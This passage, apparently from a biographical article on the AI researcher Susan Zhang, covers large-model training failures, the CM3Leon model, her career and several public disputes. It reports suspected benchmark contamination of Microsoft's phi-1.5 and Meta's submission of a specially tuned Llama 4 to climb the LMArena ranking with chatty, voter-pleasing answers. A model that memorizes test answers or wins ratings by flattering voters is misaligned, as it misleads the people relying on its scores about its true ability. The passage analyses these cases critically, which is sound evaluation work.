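*Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research center, gives a much more detailed account. It describes the training of the AuroraGPT models and cites OPT-175B's restarts as a precedent. Faulty machines ended at least five of the team's jobs in two weeks. The team now reserves about 2% more machines than it needs, so that software can swap in a spare. On May 23, 2026, one run stopped producing output after step 37, with no error message. After 30 minutes without output,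 the software shut the run down, replaced a suspected faulty machine and restarted within seconds.

Zhang had regretted not using bfloat16 for OPT-175B, but the format caused Foreman and colleagues a problem that was hard to detect. Near 1, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart. Some parameters in their model started at exactly 1, and each training step's update was only about 0.000016, so the software rounded it away and the parameters didn't change for some 17,000 steps. The loss still looked reasonable, but the model's score on a science test stayed at the level of guessing. The fix was to keep the main copy of the weights in 32-bit numbers and use bfloat16 for most of the calculations.

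A second bug made the software report a loss 12 times too small. The team caught it at once in a routine comparison with an earlier run, which had started with a loss of 12.95, while the new one appeared to start at 1.07. The earlier number was plausible because an untrained model that guesses evenly among 256,128 possible tokens should have a loss of ln(256,128), or about 12.45. The training itself was correct, so without this check the mistake could have gone unnoticed for a long time. Zhang and her colleagues had complained that published papers left out details like these.

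The OPT logbook has also remained useful to people who don't plan to run the model. The technical notes *OPT-175B* use the names of the team's tools in the logbook to work out that the unnamed cloud provider was Microsoft Azure. The course *Infrastructure and platforms for training* uses the runs that Meta wasted on faulty code to teach students how to test a training program. Students first check small pieces of the code, then run the whole program briefly on a few samples, and then train for a short time on real data. They also practice stopping a run and resuming it from a checkpoint, and kill parts of a test run to see whether it recovers.

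## Work after OPT-175B and public commentary

Zhang's next papers at Meta were about models that handle images as well as text. Susan Zhang is a common name, but a January 2023 paper on scaling laws is clearly hers, since its ten authors include Stephen Roller and Naman Goyal, who led OPT-175B with her. *Jointly Training Large Autoregressive Multimodal Models* (2023) lists all ten in its references. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many smaller training runs, that predicts how the loss falls as a model gets more parameters and data. Zhang and her co-authors looked for such formulas for models that learn from several kinds of data at once.

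### CM3Leon

The other Meta paper, *Scaling Autoregressive Multi-Modal Models* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2023), introduced CM3Leon (pronounced "chameleon"), a model that can generate images from text and describe images in words. Zhang is twentieth of its 27 authors, who come from Meta's research lab FAIR and a partner institute, and she is not one of the four marked as first authors. The team trained the model with Metaseq, the OPT code, and built its text vocabulary from the OPT data, so this is almost certainly the same Susan Zhang. Her contribution is unclear and may have been mostly to the code and data reused from OPT.

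CM3Leon produces an image the way OPT-175B produces text, one token after another, whereas most image generators at the time were diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into a picture. A separate network first converts a 256-by-256-pixel picture into 1,024 tokens, each drawn from a fixed set of 8,192. The caption and picture then form one sequence, and the model learns to predict the next token.

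During training, the software also moves pieces of some sequences to the end, leaving a placeholder in each gap. The model therefore learns to fill gaps as well as continue a sequence. A user can get a caption by supplying the picture with a placeholder in place of the description.

When generating a picture, the software can make the model follow the description more closely by running it twice for each token, once with the description and once without. It then combines the two sets of scores:

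combined score = score without text + α × (score with text − score without text)

If α is 1, the combined score equals the score with the description. If α is 3, a token that scores 2 with the description and 1 without it gets a combined score of 4. The formula favors tokens that the description makes more likely over tokens that would be likely in any picture.

CM3Leon also retrieves related pictures and captions from a large collection to use as extra context. Yu and colleagues measured its picture quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs (lower is better). The largest CM3Leon, with 7 billion parameters, scored 4.88, a record at the time, and they reported that training it took a fifth of the compute used for comparable methods. The score depends heavily on retrieval. With one retrieved example instead of two it was 5.78, and with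 none it was 10.82, worse than the 7.23 of PARTI, a Google model that retrieves nothing. The team also generated eight pictures for every description and had another model pick the best.

CM3Leon's training seems to have gone much more smoothly than OPT-175B's. Yu and colleagues took the learning rate and other main settings from the scaling-law paper that Zhang had co-authored, and they report that the loss fell steadily at all three model sizes. But CM3Leon was much smaller, so this doesn't show that the same approach would have prevented the trouble at 175 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter version trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or about 340 per parameter, compared with fewer than two for OPT-175B. It still used only about a third as much compute.

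The team used only licensed pictures from the photo agency Shutterstock, to avoid disputes over who owned the training images. They then trained the model further on examples of specific tasks, including about 600,000 of editing a picture to follow a written instruction and 200,000 of producing signs and logos containing given words.

### Google DeepMind

Zhang later moved to Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab. The exact date is unclear, but she probably moved between spring 2023, when she was still giving talks about OPT-175B, and the publication of Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5, which lists a Susan Zhang as an author. The CM3Leon paper, from September 2023, doesn't narrow this down much, because papers often list the employer where an author did the work rather than their current one.

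Gemini 1.5 was a family of models that could take in very long inputs, such as hours of video or several books. The Gemini 1.5 report has more than a thousand authors, so the name alone is weaker evidence that this is the same Susan Zhang than it is on the Meta papers. Her X profile listed Google DeepMind as her employer in June 2026, which supports the match. It is not known which part of Gemini she worked on.

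A copy of the same profile from October 2026 lists no employer. She may have left or only edited the profile, so her present position cannot be established. Google lost several prominent AI researchers that summer, but their departures are not evidence about Zhang. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, left for Anthropic in June, and Jeff Dean left in August to start a company with three colleagues, according to Huxiu's *Google DeepMind高层变动* (2026), a Chinese news article.

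### The phi-1.5 dispute

Many people in AI probably know Zhang better for her posts on X than for these papers. Many of the posts are satirical, but in some she makes specific technical claims. In September 2023 she questioned the test scores of phi-1.5, a small language model from Microsoft.

The model had 1.3 billion parameters, and Microsoft reported that it matched models about five times its size on several tests. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues attribute its ability to the training data. They had used existing language models to write "textbook quality" text instead of relying on ordinary web pages. If they were right, developers could get much more out of small models by choosing better data.

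Zhang suspected that the training data for Microsoft's phi-1.5 model was contaminated with benchmark problems. According to a blog post by the machine learning researcher Pratyush Maini, she gave the model math problems laid out exactly as in a benchmark, and it solved them perfectly, but it made mistakes when she changed the layout slightly. She took this as a sign that the model had memorized the test instead of learning to do the math, and called on Microsoft to release the training data so that others could check.

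The examples suggest that the model had memorized the test, but they don't prove it. A small model that had never seen the test might behave the same way if it had seen thousands of similar exercises in the same layout, and small models are often sensitive to layout anyway. A better test would use many new problems in the original layout, which would separate knowing the format from knowing the answers. Microsoft's researchers responded to Zhang's claims at the time, but Maini doesn't join that argument or report what they said.

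Maini was more worried about the choice of topics. The phi-1.5 team had selected 20,000 topics for its synthetic text, and a team that knows which subjects the benchmarks cover can generate a lot of text about them without copying any questions. In Maini's words, textbooks are all you need "if you know which exam you are preparing for." Maini does not accuse the team of doing this on purpose.

Maini also compared phi-1.5 with OPT-1.3B, one of the small models released alongside OPT-175B. On ordinary text from the Pile, phi-1.5's perplexity was on average 2.1 times as high. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so this is like choosing among about twice as many equally likely tokens. Phi-1.5 did better on programming text, some of which came from sources in its own training data. The comparison favors OPT-1.3B, which was trained on parts of the Pile, and Maini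 concedes that it is somewhat unfair to a model trained on synthetic text. On a second test, made up of 120 GPT-4-written questions about internet slang, phi-1.5 still scored well below another model of similar size.

Later research made the suspicion more plausible without proving it. Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) shows that this method easily misses reworded questions, which contain the same problem but few of the same word sequences. Microsoft had itself reported that such a search missed synthetic training examples resembling test questions in the data for phi-1, the previous model in the series. A developer can therefore contaminate a model without meaning to, and a search that finds no matches doesn't rule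 this out.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested models on new problems written in the style of GSM8K, a popular collection of school math questions. (The first author is Hugh Zhang, of the data company Scale AI.) Several families of models, including phi, did worse on the new questions than on the old ones, as one would expect if they had overfitted to GSM8K. But contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, is probably not the full explanation. A developer who keeps choosing data and settings because they raise a GSM8K score will also end up with a model that suits GSM8K, even if the training data contains no test questions.

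Zhang was probably right to distrust phi-1.5's scores as a measure of general ability. Her stronger claim, that the model had been trained on the test questions, remains unproven. Releasing its training data would have been the most direct way to check. Meta had not released OPT-175B's training text either, but it had named the collections the text came from, and the team had recorded many of its decisions in the logbook.

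### Llama 4 and the LMArena ranking

Zhang's posts of April 2025 were about her former employer. On April 5, Meta released Llama 4 and advertised that one version, Maverick, had a score of 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. LMArena is a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings similar to those of chess players. If model A's rating is D points higher than model B's, A should win about this share of their contests:

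1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The rating measures which answers people like, so a friendly or confident answer can win even if it is wrong.

Zhang asked how Llama 4 had scored so high and mocked the long, chatty answers it gave on the site. In another post she joked that Meta had made a brilliant move by gaming the ranking, because this exposed the voters' bad taste and would discredit the whole system. The serious criticism in the joke was that a model can climb the ranking by pleasing voters without being more capable.

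Meta had also submitted to LMArena an "experimental" version of the model tuned for conversation, instead of the one people could download. It disclosed this in small print. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made this clearer. TechCrunch reported that the public version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

An anonymous post spread a rumor that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, said this was "simply not true" and that the company would never do it. He said the uneven quality that users reported came from services still adjusting their software to run the new models.

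Meta's denial doesn't address the criticism of the ranking, because LMArena has no fixed list of questions to memorize. A specially tuned model could have received a flattering rank there even if Meta didn't train on test sets. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account supports the complaint about special versions, but it isn't evidence that Meta trained on test questions.

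Zhang had worked at Meta and by then was probably working for one of its main competitors, so she was not a neutral observer. That matters little here because LMArena's own test confirmed that the two versions performed very differently.

### Criticism by social media post

Both disputes took place mainly on X, which has drawbacks for settling technical questions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) call this kind of criticism "digital frontier justice" in *Position*. Nobody independent checks the claims, arguments turn personal, and the side with more followers has an advantage. False accusations can damage honest researchers, and researchers who published bad work can ignore valid criticism until people lose interest.

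Schaeffer and colleagues propose that major machine learning conferences create a separate track for papers that refute or criticize earlier ones. Reviewers would check the evidence, the original authors could respond, and the conference would link the criticism to the original paper. One objection is that refutations can be wrong too. Schaeffer and colleagues think careful review would reduce this risk, and they give an example in which the critics of a security method later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. The proposal would suit a case like phi-1.5 fairly well, since its technical report made specific claims. It would have been too slow for Llama 4, where the main facts came out within a week.

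The paper lists a Susan Zhang as an author but gives no affiliation. Its subject fits Zhang's posts on phi-1.5 and Llama 4, but that isn't enough to attribute the paper to her.

### AI companies and their warnings

In May 2026, Zhang responded to a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI would cause high unemployment. She said that fear helps AI companies bring in revenue.

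An employer who believes AI will soon do the work of half their junior staff has a reason to buy it before competitors do. Investors may also pay more for a company whose product seems powerful enough to be dangerous.

Amodei has given other reasons for speaking out. He told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He argued that the people building the technology have a duty to be honest about this, that most workers and politicians did not see it coming, and that a warning would give them time to prepare. He also suggested a tax on AI companies' revenue, perhaps 3%, to share out the gains, and acknowledged that this was against Anthropic's financial interest.

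The tax proposal is some evidence of sincerity, though proposing a tax costs a company nothing until a government adopts it. Warnings can also hurt sales by making the public hostile and inviting regulation. More importantly, a forecast can be correct even if the company making it profits from it. Zhang's argument is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell AI, but it is little help in estimating how many jobs will disappear. Her short post about companies' motives also doesn't show what she thinks about the risks of AI in general.

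### Advice on technical careers

In June 2026 Zhang advised people in technical careers to value breadth, and work they can show others, over credentials. She had herself worked on data systems, game-playing AI and computer chips before she led the training of a language model. OPT-175B shows why breadth can matter. The team dealt with bad data, faulty machines, software bugs and the limits of 16-bit arithmetic, often at the same time, and someone who knew only one of these areas could easily have mistaken the cause of a failure.

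Her own career is less useful for judging whether credentials matter, because she has a mathematics degree from Princeton and it is hard to know whether she would have got the same early jobs without it. Some jobs also make it harder to produce work that others can inspect, since many engineers at AI companies aren't allowed to publish their code or discuss how they train their models.

### The Millennium Prize problems

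Zhang has also said she hopes machines will solve the six remaining Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute published the original list of seven in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. Grigori Perelman had solved the seventh, the Poincaré conjecture, by 2003.

Part of this has already happened. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026) recalls telling a colleague on September 1, 2026 that the time to write about AI and mathematics would be when AI solved one of these problems. They agreed this might take a while. A week later, OpenAI announced that it had solved the problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

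No one has yet solved P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) expects that solving it will take new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. But Fortnow also admits to not foreseeing, only a few years earlier, that AI would find proofs by itself, and writes, "I've given up predicting what AI will prove next".

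Open problems also avoid the difficulty Zhang raised about phi-1.5, because a model can't have memorized an answer that nobody has found. The proof of the Navier-Stokes result also has a formal version that a computer can check line by line.
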